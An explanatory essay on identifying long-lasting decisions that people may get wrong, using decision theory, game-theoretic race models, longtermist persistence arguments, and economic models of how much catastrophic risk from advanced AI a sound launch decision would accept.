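# Finding the decisions that people are likely to get wrong for the future, and changing them

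## What does it mean to get a decision wrong for the future?

Some choices affect how people live long after those who made them have died. Governments make such choices when they build a new class of weapon, and companies may make them when they release a technology whose dangers nobody fully understands. A *key decision* is a choice whose effects on welfare are large and lasting, and depend on which option the decision-maker takes. Research on key decisions draws on decision theory, game theory, the psychology of risk, and the history of arms races. Its aim is to find the key decisions that people will probably get wrong, early enough to change them. It focuses mostly on *future welfare*, meaning how well life goes after the present generation for people and any other beings that can be harmed.

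Suppose a developer has a powerful new technology and one rival. The developer can launch now, which wins the race but carries a 10% chance of disaster. Or it can spend another year on safety, which cuts that chance to 1% but leaves an even chance that the rival launches in the meantime at the same 10% risk. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) If the developer launches now and nothing goes wrong, that is little evidence that it decided well, because a launch like this ends well nine times in ten whether or not it was worth the risk.

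### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

People find it hard to judge a decision apart from its result. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), 692 people read a short medical case online. A man of 55 with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Some participants learned that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed, and all rated the decision to operate from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure when the physician had made the choice, and 1.76 and 0.90 when the patient had.

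The bias appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, though few seem to have held that view. When asked on a five-point scale whether one should take the outcome into account, the groups averaged between 4.1 and 4.5. One vignette about surgery cannot show how company boards or ministers judge a risky launch. But if they judge it the same way, they will mistake a run of lucky gambles for good decisions.

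Philosophers disagree about whether to judge an act by its actual result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism (the view that consequences determine whether an act is right) gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. Some philosophers accept that Alice acted wrongly, but don't blame her. Others find that absurd and judge an act by the consequences the person foresaw or could have foreseen. In another example, Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he was not paying attention. He did not foresee the harm but easily could have, so by the standard of foreseeable consequences Bob acted wrongly and Alice did not.

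Foreseeable consequences are the right standard for catching bad decisions in advance. Actual outcomes are known too late, and a standard based on what people did foresee would excuse a developer that missed a danger because it skipped its safety tests.

### Expected value, and whose value it is

The developer in the example could have known the odds. With the odds, we can compare options by their *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

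EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the developer, losing is worth 20, and a disaster is worth −300. Launching now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60. If the developer waits and the rival holds off, the developer launches at 1% risk, for an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 300 = 96. If the rival goes first, the expected value is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −12. These two cases are equally likely, so waiting is worth 42 on average, and the developer should launch now.

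The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory, a general form of this rule, as the prevailing theory of how to choose well given one's own ends. It also sets out four standing challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded values, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Imprecise probabilities are an immediate problem for key decisions. A real developer would have a range of estimates, or engineers who disagree, rather than a single figure of 10%. It is harder still to say how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable in a sound decision.

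So launching is right given the developer's own aims, but it may still be wrong given the welfare of everyone affected. Most people do not care which company wins. For them, launching now means a 10% chance of disaster, and waiting means a 5.5% chance, the average of 1% and 10%. Waiting is better for them unless having the technology up to a year sooner is worth an extra 4.5 percentage points of risk. The encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism notes that competitions tend to produce this split, because an act can be best from the competitor's point of view while stopping it is best from an observer's.

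"Everyone affected" includes people not yet born, and counting them can raise the stakes enormously. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, argues that because humanity may last for millions, billions or trillions of years, the general path our descendants follow matters most in expectation. Beckstead did not claim to be very confident in this. In an interview, *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017), he gave three objections: that people who need not ever exist count for less, that later benefits are worth less than earlier ones, and that nobody can predict so far ahead. The launch example doesn't depend on whether these objections are right, because a disaster would harm people alive today, and counting later people only adds to the case for preventing it.

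### Four sources of failure

A *judgment error* is a choice that is wrong by the decision-maker's own aims, because of false beliefs or faulty reasoning. Suppose the developer would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead of 300, because its owners and staff would die in it. Launching now is then worth −10 and waiting is worth 3.5, so the developer should wait. But if its managers wrongly believe that the risk of launching now is 1%, both for themselves and for the rival, launching seems worth 89 and waiting 49. They will then launch, even though waiting would serve their own aims better.

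An *externality* is a cost or benefit to people whom the decision-maker does not take into account. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the standard example of a factory that counts its own costs but ignores those of the people living in its smoke. The factory produces too much because its private cost of production is lower than the cost to society. Similarly, a developer that values a disaster at −300, when the harm to everyone else would be many times greater, launches too soon even though it has made no mistake about the facts.

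In *collective action problems*, each party's reasonable choice produces a result that is worse for all. Suppose the rival is in the same position as the developer, the disaster cost is again 300 for each, and each has an even chance of winning if both launch now or both wait. The expected values are as follows, with the developer's first in each pair.

| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
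| **Developer waits** | 56.4, 56.4 | −12, 60 |
| **Developer launches** | 60, −12 | 24, 24 |

The developer does better by launching whether the rival waits (60 against 56.4) or launches (24 against −12). The rival faces the same payoffs, so both launch and each gets 24, when each could have had 56.4 if both had waited. Both launching is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest reason why rivals who see the danger might still race.

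The last source is the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of many parties can take a harmful action, the party most optimistic about it decides for everyone. Suppose ten developers could each launch something that shouldn't be launched, and each, after studying the question, has only a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to launch. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them launches is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

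A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another. Better information can correct a judgment error. If the managers are shown that the risk is 10%, they will wait. But better information may do nothing for a collective action problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each player knows its own payoffs, and that it remains valid when the players also know everything about each other. Even if both developers agreed on every number in the table above, they would still launch.

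But news that changes the payoffs can change the decision. If both developers learned that each would lose 400 in a disaster, launching would be worth 50 and waiting 55.4 to a developer whose rival waited. Each would then prefer to wait if it trusted the other to wait too. Without that trust, launching would still be its best choice.

Correcting an externality requires changing what the decision-maker pays. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do to others. In the original example, launching beats waiting by 18 and adds 4.5 percentage points to the risk of disaster. A tax equal to the expected harm to others would make waiting the better choice for the developer if a disaster would do them more than 400 of harm in total. Helbling also describes Ronald Coase's alternative, in which the people affected bargain with the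 polluter and pay for restraint. That requires clear property rights, low negotiation costs and no uncertainty, and people who do not exist yet cannot negotiate.

Better information only partly solves the problem of the most optimistic actor. If better research halved each developer's chance of error to 5%, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten would launch. Real decisions will often involve several of these failures at once. A developer can underrate a danger, ignore later generations and fear a rival, and correcting its estimate of the danger would solve only the first of these problems.

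### Speed and direction

Waiting a year gives up some speed for a lower risk, and many people would hesitate at that trade. In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the benefits of past progress don't imply that faster progress is better for the future. The inference seems natural because progress in science and wealth has made lives longer and better for two centuries.

Christiano accepted the historical record and agreed that faster progress would greatly benefit people living in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred. But he argued that material progress has to level off at some point, because exponential growth would run into physical limits long before the sun burns out. People living after that will have much the same quality of life whether it levels off early or late. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth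 century far more pleasant, and then the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

A disaster or some other irreversible change could make a permanent difference. Christiano's main premise is that people create nearly all the problems that could permanently change human affairs. Faster progress lets people cope with these problems sooner, but it also brings the problems sooner, at almost the same rate. So the direction of progress, meaning how fast people learn to solve such problems compared with how fast they create them, matters more than its overall speed.

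A reader replied that some threats come from outside, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes or aliens, and that progress doesn't affect when they arrive but gives civilisation a better chance against them. Christiano put the chance of such an event below 0.01% a year, too small to matter much. The reader thought it was even lower, but pointed out that 0.01% a year adds up to about one in ten over a thousand years of continuing progress. Christiano answered that an extra year of progress removes only one year's worth of that risk, and that working directly on asteroids or volcanoes would very likely remove more for the same money.

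Later evidence supports Christiano's view that natural risk is small. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) inferred from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Christiano's ceiling of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, is above both. A yearly chance of 1 in 87,000 adds up to about 1% over a thousand years. The bound covers only extinction, so lesser natural disasters could still do lasting damage more often.

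The same reader also objected, more convincingly, that although people have deliberately sped up progress, it was not clear that anyone had ever managed to change its direction. Christiano named better institutions and better decision-making as fields with past successes. This disagreement is about what works in practice, so figures on asteroids have no bearing on it.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), the philosopher Toby Ord expresses the disagreement as simple sums. Let q(t) be the quality of life in year t, rising over time, and let T be humanity's last year. The total is q(1) + q(2) + … + q(T). Now suppose all progress happens a year earlier. If something outside human control fixes the end date, the total becomes q(2) + … + q(T+1), so humanity swaps a year at today's quality for one at the final, much higher quality. If progress itself causes the end, for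 instance through a fatal invention, the end also comes a year earlier. The total is then q(2) + … + q(T), so humanity loses the year q(1) and gains nothing. Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely, and he does not call faster progress bad. The past rise in living standards is consistent with both cases, so it cannot settle the question.

### Broad and targeted attempts

If direction matters, we need to know how to influence it. Beckstead's thesis distinguishes between broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future. Broad attempts, such as improving education for talented young people, rely on unforeseeable benefits that spread outwards. Targeted attempts, such as preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth, aim at a specific effect. Many efforts fall somewhere in between. Beckstead's talk the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*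 (2013), described the choice as one between working on specific pivotal challenges and strengthening humanity's capacity to deal with whatever comes.

The main reason to favor broad interventions over narrow ones is our ignorance of the future. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* quotes Beckstead's example of someone in the year 1500 who reads a novel featuring a telephone and resolves to help later generations communicate over long distances. Drafting telephone designs would have been a waste of time, but teaching, or defending science against its political and religious enemies, might have done some good. Beckstead's thesis argues similarly that nobody can tell beforehand which small but lasting changes in values or institutions will be important, so the promising ways to bring them about are indirect.

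The main reason to choose targeted work is that some dangers are visible now and few people work on them. According to the EA Forum entry, Ord replies to the example from 1500 that most of today's existential risk (the risk of extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's prospects) comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century, so a person in 1500 could not have targeted it. Ord adds that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding. Broad work would have to be remarkably productive to make up for that difference, though the ratio does not prove that the next pound does more good in targeted work. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord also observes that an effort against a catastrophe in the near future can have an expected value proportional to the value of everything that would come after it.

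Beckstead moved towards targeted work over the years. Beckstead told Wiblin in 2017 that broad causes such as economic growth already have plenty of supporters, and that the arguments about particular dangers, including AI, had held up better than expected. Beckstead also said that people should favour broad work if they think nobody can plan for technologies more than five or ten years away, but have more reason to choose targeted work if they think people can anticipate and prepare for some of the dangers. Trying to change a single launch decision is about as targeted as an intervention can be. It requires recognising the decision while it is still open and having grounds for thinking that its effects will last, but it doesn't require foreseeing the distant future in any detail.

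## Which decisions have effects that last?

Few decisions make much difference a thousand years later. A war or a new law can change millions of lives and still have little effect after a few generations, and some lasting changes would have happened anyway. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives a way to work out how much of the value of one feature of the world, such as a law, a technology or the survival of humanity, depends on a particular event. *Significance* is how good or bad the feature is per year. *Persistence* is how long it lasts, and *contingency* is the share of that time for which it would not have existed without the event.

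T is how long the feature lasts if the event happens, and ΔT and ΔV are how much the event changes the feature's duration and total value.

Significance = ΔV/ΔT, persistence = T, contingency = ΔT/T

The product of the three is ΔV, the value that the event adds or destroys.

Suppose a laboratory publishes the design of a weapon, and the weapon does 10 units of harm a year until someone finds a defence a century later. If nobody else would have published the design, the significance is −10, the persistence is 100 years and the contingency is 1, so publishing does 1,000 units of harm. But if a rival laboratory would have published the same design five years later, the first laboratory adds only five of the hundred years. The significance and persistence stay the same, but the contingency falls to 0.05, so stopping the first laboratory would prevent only 50 units of harm.

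Rough estimates of the three factors can be useful, because decisions may differ in importance by many orders of magnitude. But averaging each factor separately and then multiplying the averages is a mistake. Suppose the weapon would do 10 units of harm a year, and two cases are equally likely: the harm would last 10 years and nobody else would have published the weapon, or the harm would last 200 years and a rival would have published it 2 years later. Publishing does 100 units of harm in the first case and 20 in the second, for an average of 60. Multiplying 10 by the average persistence (105 years) and the average contingency (0.505) gives about 530. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this error by defining the factors in terms of expected value and expected duration.

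### Extinction, release and lock-in

Human extinction is the clearest case of a lasting effect, since nobody would be left to reverse it. Other effects last because people can't take back what they have released, such as a published design, an escaped virus or an animal that breeds in the wild. Descendants of the rabbits that a landowner released in Australia in 1859 still damage farms there. However, an irreversible release doesn't always do lasting harm. A vaccine can end an epidemic even if the virus survives, so how long the harm lasts depends on how soon people find a defence. A decision to publish a discovery may also make little lasting difference if other laboratories are close to making the same discovery.

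Institutions and values can also last. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, defines *lock-in* as civilisation entering a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. This could happen if whoever controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can, used it to enforce a constitution indefinitely. Digital enforcers could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check their current goals against the originals, so the regime would not weaken as its founders died. Lock-in could also happen in space if star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, because the groups that settle first could then keep their territory and values for good. Even a short-lived regime could matter if it led to one of these outcomes. The paper gives the example of a dictator who holds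 power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and gets artificial general intelligence before those 20 years end.

The paper argues against Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding an *existential catastrophe* (extinction or a comparable permanent loss). In the main counterexample, terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. Maxipok favours the world government, even though the expected loss is larger than the expected gain.

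ΔEV = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for acting and not acting. If the future is worth 100 without a world government, and bioterrorism is the only danger, forming one changes expected value by 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4. Under maxipok, only the gain of 1 matters, so forming the government is the right choice. The total of −4 assumes that the loss is permanent. If the government and its effects ended after a tenth of the future's value had been realized, the loss would be 0.5 instead of 5, and forming the government would increase expected value.

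Bostrom defends Maxipok by arguing that likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between, perhaps because any decent civilisation would keep improving until it was close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might never come to care about what is good. Groups with different values could also divide space between them, which would make the future neither very good nor very bad overall.

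According to the paper, lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, but it gives no calculation. Even if that is right, the two may not be equally important. A lock-in that removes 5% of the future's value would have to be twenty times as likely as extinction to do the same expected damage. So lock-in matters as much as survival only if the possible regimes differ greatly in value, or if people can influence lock-in more easily than they can prevent extinction.

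### How quickly effects come undone

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) quantifies how long a decision's effects last. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our acts affect the far future, and the challenge is that people may be unable to predict those effects. Tarsney models an attempt to put the world into a better state and keep it there. The attempt stops making a difference if an unrelated event later destroys the better state, or brings it about after the attempt has failed. For example, if the aim is for civilisation to survive, a later war could destroy it anyway, or a new intelligent species could evolve and replace a humanity that had died out.

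If these events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). At one event per 10,000 years, this is 37% after 10,000 years and less than 0.005% after 100,000. If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the attempt is

EV = p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = pv(1 − e^(−rT))/r

Here p is the increase in the chance of reaching the better state, v is how much better that state is per year, and T is the time when Earth becomes uninhabitable.

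Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries with spending it on reducing existential risk. The health programmes would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, which Tarsney treats as one unit of value. For existential risk, Tarsney assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so p, the resulting increase in the chance of survival, is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney values civilisation on Earth at 600,000 units a year, and the model covers the 500 million years that begin a thousand years from now.

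In another version of the model, humanity settles other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The value at stake then grows roughly with the cube of time, as settlers spread out in every direction. The formula becomes

EV = p × ∫₀ᵀ (v + w × n(t)) e^(−rt) dt

where w is the value per star per year, n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t, and T is now the time when the last stars burn out. The results for $1 million of spending on existential risk are as follows, in units of what the health programmes would achieve.

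| Rate of cancelling events (r) | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 years | 0.012 | 47 million |

Spending on existential risk does more good when the figure is above 1. That requires r to be below about 0.000135 a year if humanity settles the stars, and below about 0.000000012 a year if it stays on Earth. If r falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the effect lasts ten times as long, so the figure grows tenfold if humanity stays on Earth. With settlement it grows 10,000-fold, because the settled region is also up to a thousand times larger.

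Tarsney chose cautious values for most of the other inputs. If $1 million reduced risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system supported a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the threshold without interstellar settlement would rise to 0.006 a year.

Nobody knows what r is, and this uncertainty favours the long-term option. Tarsney thinks we should put the chance of humanity settling the stars at one in a thousand or more, and the chance that r would then be one in a million or lower at one in a thousand or more. This is enough to make the spending on existential risk worth about 47 units. But nearly all of that value comes from the one-in-a-million chance that both are true, and even then the money has only a 2 in 100 trillion chance of making the difference. Tarsney worries that it may be fanatical to rely on such tiny chances of enormous gains.

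Tarsney's p is tiny because one donor can do so little, but some decision-makers have far more influence. If the disaster in the earlier launch example meant extinction, waiting a year would cut the risk by 4.5 percentage points. That is about two trillion times Tarsney's p, so the case for waiting would not depend on a very small probability.

Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions or values than for survival, because people can undo a reform, or achieve it later if they fail now. Forethought's argument implies that advanced AI could bring r close to zero for institutions too. Both could be right if most reforms fade but those in force at lock-in persist.

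### Can anyone tell what an act will do?

Tarsney's model assumes that we can tell which acts make the better state more likely. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes between simple and complex sources of ignorance about this. Helping an elderly woman across the road could hold up traffic, change which children people conceive, and so cause or prevent the birth of a dictator. Greaves argues that since we have no reason to think either outcome more likely, we can ignore both. Bed nets against malaria are harder to judge. They save lives but also affect population growth, and the evidence about the long-run effects of that change is mixed. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a short reply, argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

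In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) argue that even everyday choices are rarely simple in Greaves's sense. Getting up early might make you more productive, which might influence later generations, and there are far too many such possibilities to work through. If long-run effects make up most of an act's value, either it is unclear how anyone could choose rationally or choosing takes an absurd amount of effort. Calculating expected value with best-guess probabilities doesn't solve this, because the answer could depend on whether getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ or a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing a catastrophe, and nobody can tell such chances apart. They propose that people can rationally use simple rules that ignore many long-term effects.

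However, they do not think we are always clueless, and suggest we may be reasonably certain that nuclear disarmament would improve the future. That example is debatable, because some strategists believe nuclear weapons have prevented wars between great powers.

*The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad, 2021) argues that long-term effects outweigh short-term ones in only a few decisions. One reason is that most effects fade. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, economists found no significant differences between the most and least affected areas in measures such as population, poverty and consumption. These studies compare areas within a country, so they could miss effects on a whole country or on the world, such as Hiroshima's influence on how governments think about nuclear weapons. Researchers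 have found some effects that seem to have lasted for centuries, including lower trust in the parts of Africa that the slave trade hit hardest, but others dispute many of these findings.

When there is little evidence, possible benefits and harms also tend to cancel out. Thorstad discusses Beckstead's suggestion that preventing blindness in children might do more good through long-run economic development than by sparing them blindness. One child's career is unlikely to permanently change a country's economy if an atomic bomb did not permanently change a city's. A child who keeps their sight could grow up to fight climate change or to be one of the world's greatest polluters. Treating some group of seventeen children on particular days might greatly improve the course of history, but no donor could identify those children.

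These objections mostly do not apply to the US Congress's decision in the 1990s to fund the Space Guard Survey, which has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across for $70 million. Extinction would be permanent, astronomers can forecast impacts well, and Congress had a workable programme to fund. Thorstad puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life saved, but the stated inputs give a much higher figure. Thorstad assumes one impact every 600,000 years, a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact causes extinction, and 10¹³ future lives, the lowest estimate cited. On these assumptions, a century of protection would save about 1,700 expected lives at about $42,000 each, while health programmes can save a life today for several thousand dollars. With 10¹⁵ future lives, still near the bottom of Thorstad's range, the cost falls to about $420 per life, which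 makes the survey better value than health programmes.

### Lasting decisions and bad decisions

These tests exclude most decisions, but applying them requires guesses. Nobody has observed how quickly effects disappear over millions of years, and a decision that leads to lock-in may look minor at the time, just as the dictator's first ten years in power might.

Contingency also depends on whose decision we examine. Suppose two laboratories are about to publish the same weapon design a year apart, and the weapon will do harm for a century. Stopping only the first laboratory prevents one year of harm, stopping only the second prevents none, and stopping both prevents all of it. Their joint choice is therefore a key decision, even though neither laboratory's choice looks like one on its own.

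Some decisions with lasting effects are good ones, such as Congress's decision to fund the asteroid survey. To find decisions worth changing, we need to know the *default choice* (what the decision-maker would do if nobody intervened) and whether it carries more risk than someone deciding well would accept.

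## How much risk of catastrophe would a sound decision accept?

A risk of catastrophe is too high if another available option is better in expectation. The simplest alternative is to do without the technology forever. Let V be the value of the future without the technology and V′ its value if the technology succeeds, and count a disaster as zero. If the chance of disaster is p, the gamble is worth (1 − p)V′. This is more than V when

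p < 1 − V/V′

If the technology would make the future 10% more valuable, the highest acceptable risk is about 9%. If it would double the future's value, the limit is 50%. When a disaster is worse than zero, the formula still works if we add the same amount to every value so that the disaster is worth zero. Suppose success is worth 100, going without is worth 20 and a disaster is worth −300. Adding 300 to each gives a limit of 1 − 320/400, or 20%.

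Counting more people does not by itself change the limit. If the gains and losses affect a thousand times as many people, V and V′ both grow a thousandfold, so their ratio stays the same. The size of the future matters much more when the decision-maker can wait.

### The option to wait

Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay would cut the risk from 20% to 18% but reduce the value of success by 1%, perhaps because some people would die before they could benefit. Launching now is worth 0.80 of V′, while waiting is worth 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.812 of V′. Waiting is better, even if the technology would double the future's value, in which case a 20% risk would be well below the acceptable limit if the only choice were to launch now or never.

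After a year, the developer faces the same choice again. If every year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the benefit of waiting shrinks while the cost stays at 1%. With a yearly cost of c and a risk that falls at a rate of s, the best time to launch is when

p = c/(c + s)

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, s is about 0.105, so the developer should wait about eight years, until the risk is just under 9%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses a similar model, in which the downside of waiting is the chance that some other catastrophe happens first. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish developers should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger.

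Waiting helps only if people use the time to make the technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two sources of danger from AI. A dangerous system adds risk every month it is in use, and building a more powerful system adds risk at each step, however slowly developers take it. Without safety progress, going slower only adds months of exposure to the dangerous system.

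Waiting can bring a large benefit if safety research makes progress in the meantime. In Gan's main scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A laboratory could instead put all its computing power into safety research at first, then develop as planned and finish no more than a year late. This would lower the risk to 8% and reduce the value of its services to customers by 13% over five years. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

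Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), calculates the value of a small delay in a similar scenario. Starting from full speed, a one-month delay would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to about 27%, a relative gain of over 8%. Waiting is therefore worthwhile unless the losses from waiting outweigh that gain. Competing laboratories may still refuse to wait, because each bears only part of the risk it creates.

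### How much is extra wealth worth?

To apply the break-even formula to AI, we need to know how much better success would make people's lives. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), by an economist at Stanford, shows that the answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. Whenever γ is above 1, no amount of wealth can raise welfare past a fixed limit.

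In Jones's first model, consumption grows by 10% for each year that society uses AI, but each year also carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should continue until

v = g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, and society should stop when it reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, it takes only 4.5 years, consumption grows by 57%, and the total risk is 4%. With a yearly risk of 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't use the AI at all, because g/δ would be 5 and v is already higher. Jones made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

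The second model has a single risk of extinction, when society adopts AI, so the break-even formula applies directly. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest acceptable risk if AI raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite, with the death rate either unchanged or halved in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
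|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%. On Jones's scale, welfare is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, and ordinary growth would close much of that gap without AI.

Longer lives make a much larger difference. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year in addition to the death rate, so the present value of one unit of welfare a year is 1/0.02 = 50 without AI and 1/0.015 = 67 with it. This gain alone justifies a risk of 1 − 50/67, or about 25%.

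Giving the future more weight, by using a lower discount rate, can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, a lower rate reduces the acceptable risk because there is more to lose. If AI also extends lives, a lower rate makes the extra years more valuable, which can raise the limit. It rises to 91% in one of Jones's examples, where the population grows faster when fewer people die. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

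These limits apply to a gamble that will not get safer with time, because the model leaves out safety research and delay. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling before doing this calculation. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include a pause. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found cases where pausing is best.

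### Whose lives count?

Nick Bostrom has written two papers on how long to wait, and he reaches very different conclusions in them. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from the enormous number of people who could live if humanity settled other star systems. Each second of delay loses trillions of these potential lives, but galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a tiny part of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that if all future people count equally, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

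In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks instead what would be best for people alive now. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive will otherwise die. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If the choice were now or never, launching would therefore increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

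The 97% limit comes from adding up expected years of life, and it ignores how those years are distributed among people. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would pass the same test. Jones's model similarly treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the risk of extinction worse, and Jones acknowledges that this could justify lower limits.

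Bostrom's next model adds the option to wait. About 2.5% of people die in each year of delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is only eight months. The table compares this result with two illustrative cases that apply the formula for waiting to the same starting risk and rate of safety progress.

| Main cost of waiting | Share of value lost per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
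|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive die before launch | about 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| Another existential catastrophe may happen first | 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| One year of a billion-year future is lost | 0.0000001% | 160 years | 1 in 100 million |

The advice differs mainly because of the premise about who counts. If only people now alive count, a year's delay takes away a large part of what they stand to gain. If everyone who might ever live counts, the loss from a year's delay is almost nothing, and the best reason to hurry is that another catastrophe could happen first. The last two rows assume that safety research would keep reducing the risk at the same rate for decades, which may be too optimistic.

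The short wait in the first row also depends on how much longer people would live. If success raised life expectancy to 60 years instead of 1,400, the best wait in Bostrom's model would be about 11 years. Discounting matters less in this case. A discount rate of 3% a year lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years.

Bostrom also suggests that a delay may do the most good once developers have a finished system to study, because safety research may go fastest then. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months after that point, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. Bostrom advises moving quickly until such a system exists and then being ready to pause before releasing it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by moving development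 to less careful countries.

Critics objected to the premise when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online. One argued that people also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as the world not ending. Another said that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the paper doesn't endorse counting only existing people, but that this view may deserve some weight within a more complex one. The paper leaves the case for future generations to later work, so its short waits are not Bostrom's overall advice.

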